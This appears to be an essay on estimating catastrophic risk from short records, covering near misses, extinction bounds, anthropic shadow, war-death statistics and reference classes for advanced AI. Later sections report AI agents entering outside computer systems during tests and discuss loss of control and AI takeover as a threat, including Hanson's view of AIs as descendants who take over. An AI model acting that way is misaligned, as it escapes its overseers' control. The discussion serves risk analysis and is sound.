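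People tend to judge a near miss more like a success than a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager got similar ratings for the near miss and the success but clearly different ones for the failure, even though only chance separated the near miss from the failure. In a second set of studies, people with information about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people without it.

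The proposed explanation is that participants with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, asking an organisation for its official risk figure won't reveal the problem, because the figure can stay the same while people take more chances.

Near misses seem to make even experts less cautious. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied decisions about flood insurance and evacuation. According to a press release on Newswise, members of the public and professional risk experts who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance or none at all, and were less willing to evacuate.

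In *Close encounters*, Dillon separates "resilient" near misses, which people remember as a disaster they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as a disaster that almost happened. People take fewer precautions after the first kind than after the second. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) traced part of this difference to mood. People who heard about a near miss that did no visible damage became more optimistic in general, and the more optimistic people took less protective action.

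Most of these experiments used hypothetical choices, and real behaviour may differ. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed the state. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, and found that the earlier false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to evacuate.

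A count of near misses also depends on people reporting them. The business professor Peter Madsen studied two decades of unmanned NASA flights and found that staff were less likely to report near misses in periods when NASA put less emphasis on safety (BYU News, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, 2014). So a fall in reported near misses may mean that the system is getting safer or that people are reporting fewer of the near misses that occur.

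### The bound on natural extinction

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this record to put an upper bound on the yearly chance that natural causes wipe out the species. The bound covers causes nobody has thought of yet, which a list of known threats, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would miss.

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Compared with a rate close to zero, a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 makes 200,000 years of survival only a tenth as likely, and a risk of about 1 in 14,000 makes it a millionth as likely. The paper treats 1 in 87,000 as a modestly confident upper bound and 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain one. This is essentially the rule of three with different cut-offs. Counting from the emergence of the genus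 *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the first bound to 1 in 870,000.

These are upper bounds, and other evidence suggests that the true rate may well be lower. Estimates for mammals run up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, close to Pinker's figure. One recent estimate puts very large volcanic eruptions at about one every 17,000 years, which is more often than the modest bound would allow if each one caused human extinction. But the worst eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found evidence of communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

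None of this carries over to nuclear weapons or any other new technology. The calculation works only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over the whole period, and for 199,900 of those 200,000 years nobody could have started a nuclear war. A new technology's own record begins when people start using it. Suppose a new technology has existed for ten years without causing some particular disaster. The three rules then give very different results from those for the long record:

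| Quiet record | Rule of three (upper bound) | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30% a year | 8.3% a year | 4.5% a year |
| 80 years | 3.75% a year | 1.2% a year | 0.6% a year |
| 200,000 years | 0.0015% a year | 0.0005% a year | 0.00025% a year |

The 30% is a rough figure, since the approximation is poor for short records (the exact bound is 26%), and it does not mean that a ten-year-old technology is that dangerous. A forecaster can learn almost nothing from its record about risks of a few per cent a year or less.

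Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, Kennedy's odds of nuclear war would make the extinction risk in 1962 more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. They conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but admit that the evidence for this is much more speculative. They also warn against dismissing dangers from future technology, such as biotechnology or artificial general intelligence, because nuclear weapons would have seemed just as implausible a century ago.

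The long record is still useful when someone claims that modern conditions have made a natural danger worse. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern life has made the natural risk at least 14 times higher, or 870 times higher on the tightest bound. Air travel and crowded cities might do that, and putting a number on the increase lets people check the claim.

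### The anthropic shadow

Even the long record of human survival may not be evidence of safety. If humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to work out the odds, so anyone who does work them out will find an unbroken history, however dangerous it was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the chance of catastrophes that would have prevented anyone from observing them. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of histories that nobody could look back on.

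Their main example is a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, with humanity having a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Each period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive, and a 45% chance of one that kills everyone. Survivors can look back only on the first two kinds of period, so they will typically find eruptions in 5 out of every 55 periods, or 1 in 11, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

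In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts this arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question. It predicts what survivors would see given a known rate, but real survivors have to estimate the rate from what they see. They must use all their evidence, including their own survival, and long survival would be very unlikely if deadly eruptions were common.

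Suppose people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, a rate of 1 in 11. They want to know whether the true chance per period is 1/2 or 1/11.

- Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the true chance is 1/11.
- Given that they survived, finding exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the true chance is 1/2. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
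- Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by about 5,000 to one.

Someone who got two heads in 22 coin flips would have exactly the same 5,000-to-one evidence that the coin's chance of heads is 1/11 rather than 1/2. The shadow is real, but it doesn't change the survivors' estimate once they count their own survival as evidence. Thomas calls correcting for the shadow a form of base-rate neglect, because people who do it forget how unlikely they should have thought a high rate was to begin with.

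He defends this result by changing an ordinary case one step at a time. Jacob flips a coin many times to find its bias, and everyone agrees that he should trust the frequency of heads. In the second case, Jacob has a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads, but it stays silent throughout these flips. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no more information about the coin. The third case replaces heads with eruptions and barks with extinctions, and a Martian called Jill studies the Earth from a safe distance. She can reason as Jacob did. In the last case, Jack lives on Earth and knows everything that Jill knows. Jill could have observed a fatal eruption and Jack could not, but neither of them did. The only relevant thing Jack knows and Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and this is no more likely at one eruption rate than at another. So Jack should reach the same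 estimate as Jill.

Thomas acknowledges that the move from Jacob to Jill is the most controversial. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and coin flips normally don't. On some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world, that difference matters and can lead to the "doomsday argument" that humanity will probably end sooner than one would otherwise think. Thomas answers that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, without first having to settle what they would believe if they had no idea who they were. That seems right to me as a working rule, though it will not satisfy everyone who studies these puzzles.

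*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the original argument would work only if there were a very large number of inhabited planets and people reasoned as if they were randomly picked from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. With a broader group of observers, the argument fails or becomes a version of the doomsday argument. It is also hard to say what "the same point" would mean on another planet.

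The post also gives a good example of how survival can be evidence. Someone picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. They point it at themselves, pull the trigger and survive. If they have learned nothing from surviving, they should be indifferent about switching guns for a second round. But people who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch survive both about once in a thousand.

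Thomas's argument also affects the bound on natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several corrections for the anthropic shadow. In their simplest model, the bounds changed by less than a factor of two. The correction became severe only when they assumed that a species needs an almost fixed time, close to 200,000 years, before it can do science. They found this implausible, partly because signs of modern behaviour appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. If Thomas is right, the bound needs no correction even under that assumption, because making the correction means assuming that humans survived long enough to become scientists, which discards their survival as evidence.

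The dispute matters much less for nuclear weapons. Most possible uses of one since 1945 would have left plenty of people alive to notice, so the record of non-use would need little correction even if Ćirković and colleagues were right. The record's main weakness is still that it covers only 80 years.

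## Telling a lasting improvement from a lucky run: war deaths since 1945

No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as either world war did. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace" in 1986, and in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) Steven Pinker presented it as part of a centuries-long decline in violence. Researchers have proposed several causes, including nuclear deterrence, democracy, trade, peacetime alliances such as NATO, and the United Nations. Some also think people came to see war as evil rather than natural or even good.

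Any of these could have made war less likely. But very large wars were rare before 1945 too, so the world may just have been lucky since then. Wars, unlike nuclear attacks, happen often enough to study statistically, but competent statisticians still disagree about whether the risk has fallen.

### Why averages of war deaths mislead

In the 1940s the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found that the sizes of wars follow a *power law*. Above some minimum size, the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) estimates that α is about 1.53 for interstate wars since 1823 with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. At that value, wars that kill at least a million people are about 30% as common as wars that kill at least 100,000. If the wars in one size bracket are ten times as deadly as those in another, the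 deadlier bracket contains about 70% fewer wars but about three times as many total deaths.

War deaths have a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that a few enormous wars account for most of them. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) analysed 570 wars between 1816 and 2007. The average war caused about 80,000 battle deaths, but fewer than 9% of the wars exceeded that figure.

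Clauset uses people's heights to illustrate the problem. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured them in random order would see long runs of tiny people between the rare giants, and during such a run might well conclude that Americans were shrinking.

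### Two thousand years of conflicts

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. They found that the distribution of death tolls has a tail so fat that, taken literally, it has no finite average. Ever larger wars would keep pushing the average up without limit as the record grew. The true average must be finite, because a war can't kill more people than are alive.

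They deal with this by stretching the scale before fitting a curve. If H is the world's population and L is the smallest conflict counted, a conflict that killed Y people becomes

φ(Y) = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L))

This hardly changes the death tolls of the wars in the record. With a population of 7.2 billion, a toll of 73 million becomes about 73.4 million. But a toll of half of humanity becomes 5 billion, and a toll of all of humanity becomes infinite. Because the stretched numbers have no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb can fit a standard fat-tailed distribution to them and convert the result back into real deaths.

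After scaling past deaths up to today's population, they estimate that the true average death toll for conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths is about 37 million, compared with an average of about 18 million in the record. The recorded average is too low because the record is too short to contain the worst wars the fitted curve allows. Their estimate of the tail barely changed when they left out up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, but that test can't show whether the same curve holds for wars far larger than any in the record.

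They also measured the gaps between large conflicts. In unscaled deaths, conflicts that killed at least 10 million people began 133 years apart on average, and those that killed at least 5 million began 93 years apart. The gaps varied so much that their average deviation was larger than their mean. If conflicts that kill at least 5 million people arrive at random, on average once every 93 years, the world has about a 52% chance of going sixty years without one. The sixty years without one that Cirillo and Taleb point to are therefore hardly evidence of a lasting improvement.

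They found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500 either. In the abstract they describe their results as "at variance" with the long peace, but in the body they write that the data count neither for nor against a structural change. The second description is the accurate one, because luck could easily have produced this record, but so could a moderate improvement.

### Replaying two centuries of interstate wars

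Clauset used a shorter record with more consistent counts. It covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He asked whether a *stationary process*, one whose underlying probabilities never change, could have produced this record.

He kept the date of each war and gave it a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, allowing repeats. Repeating this produced many invented histories in which the risk never changes, so any trend in them is luck. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The real record contains only five such wars between 1940 and 2003. About 62% of the invented histories had a stretch at least that long with no more than five large wars. About 11% had ten large wars within 27 years, which is roughly what happened from 1914 to 1939.

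The 62% is the chance that such a peace would occur anywhere in the record, not specifically at the end of it. The record has 24 large wars in 181 years. If each had been equally likely to start in any year, the chance that five or fewer would start in the last 64 years is about 10%, which supports the luck explanation less than 62% does. But 10% is probably too low, because people chose 1940 as the starting point after seeing that a quiet period followed.

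Clauset then extended the post-war pattern of one large war every 12.8 years into the future, to see when it would stand out from 95% of the stationary histories. That would take about 100 years from 2003. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. In a 2018 interview with Nautilus, *Here’s Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years, but said that a model with information on who fought, where and why might "shrink that number".

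He also calculated that, if nothing changes, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years. Since no such war appears in earlier history, he suggested that the rules of conflict must have changed at some point, though not in the last 200 years. A simpler explanation is that such a war was impossible until about 1800, when the world's population reached a billion.

### Looking for a break

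Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat replied to Cirillo and Taleb in 2016 in the statistics magazine *Significance*. According to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019), Pinker and Spagat objected that nobody could rule out a change without directly comparing the periods just before and after the Second World War. They also listed several qualitative changes that suggested a more peaceful world. Their objection about comparing periods also has some force against Clauset, because he drew his war sizes from the whole record, including the quiet decades he was testing.

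A *change-point analysis* makes the comparison without choosing the date in advance. The analyst splits the record at each possible year, fits a separate distribution to each side, and checks whether any split improves the fit enough to justify using two distributions instead of one.

Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked for a change in essentially the same 95 wars as Clauset, but modelled the full range of war sizes, while he had counted only the large ones. They found a break, after which the typical war was smaller and wars were less likely to be very large. The best estimate of its date is 1950, the year the Korean War began, though 1939 and 1965 are also likely. In an earlier University of Oslo blog post, Hjort had reached partly different conclusions from Clauset's, with 1965 as the most likely date. According to PRIO, the Peace Research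 Institute Oslo, Pinker was excited by those calculations. The method is more reliable for detecting a change in the distribution of war sizes than for dating it.

Fagan and colleagues allowed any number of breaks and included civil wars. They first tested the available methods on artificial data with a single planted break, and most failed to detect exactly one. With the methods that did best, they found changes in the real data around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994.

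Breaks in 1910 and 1950 fit the idea of an exceptionally violent interlude at least as well as they fit the idea of a long peace. Clauset counts nine large wars between 1823 and 1913, or one every 10 years. There was one every 2.7 years from 1914 to 1939, and one every 12.8 years after that. On these figures, the post-war world looks much more peaceful than the era of the world wars but hardly any more peaceful than the nineteenth century. This is weak support for using war as an example of centuries of improvement.

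Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, built a method that more readily places a break near dates the analyst already thinks important. They gave it the starting years of the two world wars, 1914 and 1939, and it found breaks in 1913 and 1946 but dropped several others that the ordinary method had found. They think this lends credence to either a long peace or a "great violence".

This only modestly supports either. The method penalises breaks far from the chosen dates, so we would expect it to drop some of them. When Jacobs and Chen applied it to oil prices, none of the breaks fell near the dates they had supplied, so it doesn't simply repeat what the analyst believes. But it gives no range of uncertainty for the dates it finds.

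### Which wars, and which deaths

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted.

| Study | Conflicts | Deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 of all kinds, AD 1–2015 | Soldiers and civilians, total and per head | No trend |
| Clauset | 95 interstate wars, 1823–2003 | Battle deaths, total | No detectable change |
| Cunen and colleagues | 95 interstate wars | Battle deaths, total | One break, around 1950 |
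| Fagan and colleagues | Civil and interstate wars | Battle deaths, total and per head | Several breaks |
| van Weezel | 570 civil and interstate wars, 1816–2007 | Battle deaths, total and per head | Probable decline per head only |

van Weezel's results show how much depends on dividing by population. For each year, he estimated the probability that later wars tended to be smaller than earlier ones. In total deaths, this probability never rose above 0.37. In deaths per head of world population, it passed 0.66, his threshold for calling a decline likely, and it was highest for a break in 1947. After that date, at most sizes, wars were only about half as common as the earlier record would have predicted.

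Pinker prefers deaths per head because they measure the risk to an ordinary person. By that measure, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China was worse than the Second World War. It may have killed 13 million of the world's 240 million people, though that estimate could be ten times too high. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that violence grows in proportion to population, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes war appear to decline.

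Both measures are legitimate, but they suit different questions. Deaths per head is the right measure for someone who wants to know their own chance of dying in a war. If that rate falls mostly because the population has grown, though, the decline is little evidence that states have become less likely to start enormous wars.

The choice between battle deaths and all deaths can matter even more. Historians commonly put the death toll of the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China at about 20 million. The Correlates of War dataset, which Clauset used for interstate wars, lists about 111,000 battle deaths for the rebellion's second phase and gives no figure for the first because the number is unknown. Battle deaths are easier to compare across two centuries, but they can also fall because army doctors save more of the wounded.

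Researchers dispute even the raw numbers. In *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006) blamed irregularities in the Correlates of War figures for an earlier finding that the risk of death in battle had stayed flat. Using revised data, they found that the risk fell significantly after the Second World War and again later.

### How long the run has to be

A rough rule for the length of a convincing run follows from how much random counts vary. Suppose the old rate would have produced N events over the run. If events arrive independently, luck alone moves the count up or down by about √N. If the true rate has fallen by a fraction d, the count will typically be lower by d × N. For a shortfall that luck would produce less than 5% of the time, d × N has to exceed about 1.64 × √N, which gives

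N > 2.7 / d²

Halving the improvement quadruples the necessary wait. For a complete stop, the exact answer is 3, which is the rule of three again.

| Change in the rate | Events expected at the old rate | Wait if events came every 6.2 years | Wait if events came every 93 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 3 | 18 years | 280 years |
| Falls by half | 11 | 67 years | 1,000 years |
| Falls by a quarter | 43 | 270 years | 4,000 years |

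The average gap between large interstate wars was 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, while Cirillo and Taleb's gap for conflicts that killed at least 5 million people is 93 years. It would take longer than a human lifetime to show statistically that conflicts that deadly have become half as frequent.

These are minimum waits, because they assume that the forecaster knows the old rate exactly and chose the starting date before seeing the data. If the old rate is taken from the whole record, with a large war every 7.5 years, the wait for the post-war pattern to stand out rises from about 67 years to about 120, and Clauset's simulations give an even longer wait.

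By the same arithmetic, failing to find a trend is weak evidence that there is none. If the rate of large interstate wars did halve in 1940, even a forecaster who knew the old rate and the date of the change would have had only about a 41% chance of detecting it by 2003 at the usual 5% level. Clauset acknowledges that his test has little power with so few large wars, and that it can rule out a dramatic shift but not a smaller one.

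### Whether a known cause shortens the wait

A significance test applies the same standard to every claim of improvement, however good the reasons for believing it. A forecaster can do better by starting from a prior that reflects those reasons. Suppose the rate of large interstate wars either stayed at its 1823–1939 level or halved in 1940. Five large wars in 64 years are about 5.7 times as likely if the rate halved, so someone who began at even odds should now be about 85% confident that it did.

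To become 95% confident, that person would typically need about 120 years at the lower rate, or about 75 years if independent evidence of a cause had already raised the prior from 50% to 75%. But even with good evidence of a cause, a person can still choose the wrong baseline. Compared with the rate for 1823–1913, the same five wars slightly favour no change over a halving.

Cunen and Hjort (2020) looked for such evidence in books. In *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, they used the frequency of the word "anti-war" in the Google Books collection as a sign of changing attitudes. The word's frequency after 1914 had its own break, most likely in 1962. Combining this data with the battle deaths moved the best estimate of the break's date from 1950 to 1965.

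This helps less than it may seem to. The calculation assumes that one underlying change caused both breaks, which Cunen and Hjort call a strong assumption. If that is wrong, adding the books only contaminates better data. The calculation also assumes that there was a break and estimates only when it happened. And people may have written "anti-war" more often in the 1960s because they were protesting against a war, in which case the word is a poor guide to what made later wars smaller.

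Evidence from outside the trend is more useful. Clauset accepts that researchers have shown convincingly that democracy, trade, alliances and international organisations reduce the risk of war. They can study these effects by comparing many pairs of countries, without waiting a century for the world total to change. But they can't easily estimate the net effect, because democracies can slide into autocracy, alliances can break up, and the trade that makes war costly may also provoke a nationalist backlash. Bernanke also had a credible explanation for the calm he described in 2004, but rising debt was working against that calm.

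Nuclear deterrence is a particularly awkward cause to rely on because it may have made war between major powers less likely but far more destructive. If, for illustration, it halved the frequency of those wars and made each one ten times as deadly, expected deaths would be five times as high, but the record would look more peaceful until such a war happened.

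## Deciding which past cases a new technology resembles

Researchers who study war disagree about which wars to count, but they have hundreds to study. A new technology has no past cases of its own, so a forecaster has to borrow a base rate from other things. This creates the *reference-class problem*. Anything belongs to many classes with different base rates, and no calculation can settle which class to use.

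The table below puts advanced AI into four classes and shows how often past cases in each class ended in ruin, meaning that the people affected died out or permanently lost control of their future. The estimates use Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k bad outcomes in n cases.

| Class | Past cases | Ended in ruin | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cultural changes | about 100 | 0 | 1% |
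| General-purpose technologies | about 24 | 0 | 4% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Arrival of more capable competitors | 3 | 3 | 80% |

The counts are rough. There is no agreed list of large cultural changes, such as the spread of literacy or the decline of religion, so 100 is only a placeholder. General-purpose technologies are ones that most of the economy comes to use, such as steam power and electricity, and economists' longer lists include about two dozen. The weapons are nuclear, chemical and biological. The last row covers Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis*, which all disappeared after modern humans spread into their regions, although researchers dispute how much modern humans were to blame.

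The estimates run from 1% to 80%, and the two highest come from only three real cases each, plus the rule's two imaginary ones. A forecaster can also change an estimate without changing the class. If the bad outcome is deliberate mass killing instead of ruin, the estimate for weapons rises from 20% to 80%, because governments have used all three kinds of weapon for that purpose. If the competitors include human societies with better weapons, the last class becomes larger and less bleak, because Japan and Siam faced such societies in the nineteenth century and kept their independence.

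### Hanson on novelty

Robin Hanson groups AI with the big changes of the last few centuries. He argued in 2026 that nearly all of them were unprecedented in some respect, so being unprecedented in some way doesn't set AI apart. He accepts that each of these changes probably carried a risk of huge losses. But people often blocked a big change in some region for a while, and he thinks this went badly for those regions on average. He therefore wants concrete reasons to expect a change to be unusually bad compared with that record before resisting it.

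His point about novelty can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose 95% of the changes that turned out fine were unprecedented in some way. Even if every disastrous change were also unprecedented, learning that AI is unprecedented would multiply the odds of disaster by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. But if a more specific feature were present in only 2% of harmless changes and in every disastrous one, learning that AI has it would multiply the odds by 50. So someone who fears AI has to name a feature that was rare among harmless changes and explain how it would lead to disaster.

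Hanson considers the usual reasons for treating AI as different from past technologies. He rejects the claims that AIs are an alien species, that they will merge into a single agent and that their effects can't be forecast. He would handle job losses through insurance and use legal liability to discourage the worst scenarios. The remaining differences, such as greater intelligence, faster change and the possibility that AIs will lie, don't seem to him to set AI apart.

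Hanson also thinks of AIs as humanity's descendants, because people make them from human writing and they inherit human values, including some respect for their ancestors. This choice of reference class is important because people expect their descendants to differ from them and eventually take over. The same loss of control that looks like extinction in the last row of the table therefore looks to him like an ordinary change of generations.

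The record of blocked changes is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, and he gives no tally of the cases. When one region blocked a change, others usually went ahead, so the first region could see the results and copy them later. These cases show what a region loses by falling behind when the world survives the change, but a disaster that hit every region at once would leave nobody to compare with. Hanson also believes that too many big cultural changes are now making the world worse, so that class is less reassuring than the zero in the table suggests.

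### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They call even these technologies "normal", and contrast their view with the habit of treating AI as a separate species. They therefore choose general-purpose technologies as the past cases AI resembles, and reject the comparison with competing species.

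*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that a long chain of events separates a more capable AI system from its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when a company develops it. A hospital, for example, has to buy the system, satisfy regulators, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, and people can intervene at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on their power lie outside the systems. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the effects to take decades, though they may be as large as those of electricity.

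"Normal" doesn't mean predictable here. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the harm some people suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. They also sensibly decline to forecast beyond the fairly advanced AI their essay describes, just as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for factories but not for computers.

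How people use AI gives their view some support. In remarks published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), the historian describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". However, *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on LessWrong, objects that a gradual impact would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. This objection seems right. Modern humans overlapped with Neanderthals for thousands of years, so a more capable competitor can also arrive gradually.

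Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) most recently restated their argument in September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, after several incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered outside computer systems during tests. They admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise before deployment, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. These concessions are substantial because the claim that risks arise at deployment had been central to the original argument.

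They still defend what they call the continuity hypothesis, the idea that dangerous behaviour becomes apparent while the systems are far from able to do serious harm. They want companies to invest in controlling agents from outside, which they think will do more good than investing further in making the agents' aims match what people want. They think people can keep control only if investment in outside control keeps pace with the agents' abilities. The "normal" outcome therefore depends on people doing quite a lot of work.

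### What trial and error needs

People rarely made a dangerous technology safe at the first attempt. They developed boilers, aircraft and drugs, watched some of them fail, and fixed the causes. This works when failures are small enough to bear, are visible enough for people to find the cause, and leave someone able to fix it.

In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, notes that the community responded by setting up a dedicated emergency response team. The damage was obvious, few businesses or households were online, and institutions could disconnect themselves.

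A rough calculation shows how much each condition matters. Suppose engineers need to learn from 20 failures before a technology is safe, and 1 failure in 1,000 is unrecoverable. The chance of getting through all 20 is 0.999^20, or 98%. If 1 failure in 20 is unrecoverable, the chance is only 36%. If people also notice just half of the failures, they have to go through about 40 to learn the same lessons, and the chance falls to 13%. Missing half of the failures matters little when unrecoverable ones are rare. At 1 in 1,000, it lowers the chance only from 98% to 96%.

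In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that AI more intelligent than people would not meet the condition of recoverability. When an inventor died in a crash or an explosion, others could learn from it and improve the design. But if people launch a superintelligent AI without making sure that it shares human values, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

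In November, Häggström replied to the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who had argued that there is no rational basis for concern because nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build machines smarter than people. If anyone could, she reasoned, they would already have built one. Häggström objected that this argument applies to every technology that doesn't exist yet. It would even rule out forecasts of economic growth, since these assume that people will invent new things.

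His historical example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Einstein and Szilard's August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons would also have lacked a rational basis.

The nuclear example works well against a blanket dismissal. It doesn't show that superintelligent AI is likely, because one famous mistake by a sceptic is no guide to how many speculative technologies came to nothing. By 1939, Szilard could also describe the mechanism in some detail, and physicists had split uranium in the laboratory. Much of the disagreement is about how closely the case against AI resembles the letter of 1939 and how closely it resembles a guess from 1932.

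### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a more general version of the worry. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter essay with Matthew van der Merwe, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Bostrom and van der Merwe observe in the essay that most of the balls so far have been beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Examples might include tools that let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions, or a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first.

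Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, there is limited power to police individuals in advance or to settle matters between states, and there are enough people with varied motives that someone would probably use a destructive technology.

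Because Bostrom's hypothesis predicts a black ball only "at some point", someone can accept it and still think that AI in particular will be fine. If 1 ball in 1,000 is black, the next one is almost certainly safe, yet 500 more draws have about a 39% chance of producing a black one. The long run of safe draws is also less reassuring if later inventions tend to be more powerful, because a forecaster can't treat later balls as a random sample of the same mixture.

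Whether an invention is a black ball depends on a society's defences and institutions. An engineered virus, for example, is much less dangerous in a world that can make vaccines in weeks. Bostrom allows for this in his "unless" clause, but his urn metaphor makes it easy to forget, because a ball's colour stays the same whatever else people have drawn.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an entry in a contest for criticisms of effective altruism, attacks the hypothesis and the case Bostrom builds on it for surveillance and global government. A reader replying on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the essay makes Bostrom's claim too broad. On this reading, Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if there is a biological black ball so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. Otherwise he treats the hypothesis as a reason for surveillance only in proportion to its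 probability, and he also discusses the drawbacks. That seems the fairer reading, but it leaves open how probable the hypothesis is, which we can't learn from the urn analogy.

### Jumps in capability and jumps in harm

Trial and error has less time to work if a technology improves suddenly, so it helps to know how often that has happened. AI Impacts, a research group, measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it clearly broke from the past trend.

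Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps in some of the 37 or 38 trends the group examined (Grace gives both numbers). The events include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. About 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump.

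That 32% is not a base rate for technology in general. According to AI Impacts (2019), the researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for trends with jumps in them. AI Impacts (2015) describes the result as at most a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. But people's impressions of where the jumps are can also be unreliable. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, was a separate attempt to estimate a base rate. According to a comment on the post from AI Impacts, the two investigations had eight technologies in common. The post listed seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts found only three.

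The results also depend on how the researchers extended each trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating, as the data on warships suggest.

Large jumps were rare. Grace's average is about 0.001 per trend per year, which gives a single trend a 2% chance of a jump over twenty years. The choice of trends raises this figure, while the long ancient records lower it, since most of the jumps happened after 1800. If trends were independent, a forecaster who followed 50 of them for twenty years would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one jump. So a jump in some trend is weak evidence that the trend one cares about will jump.

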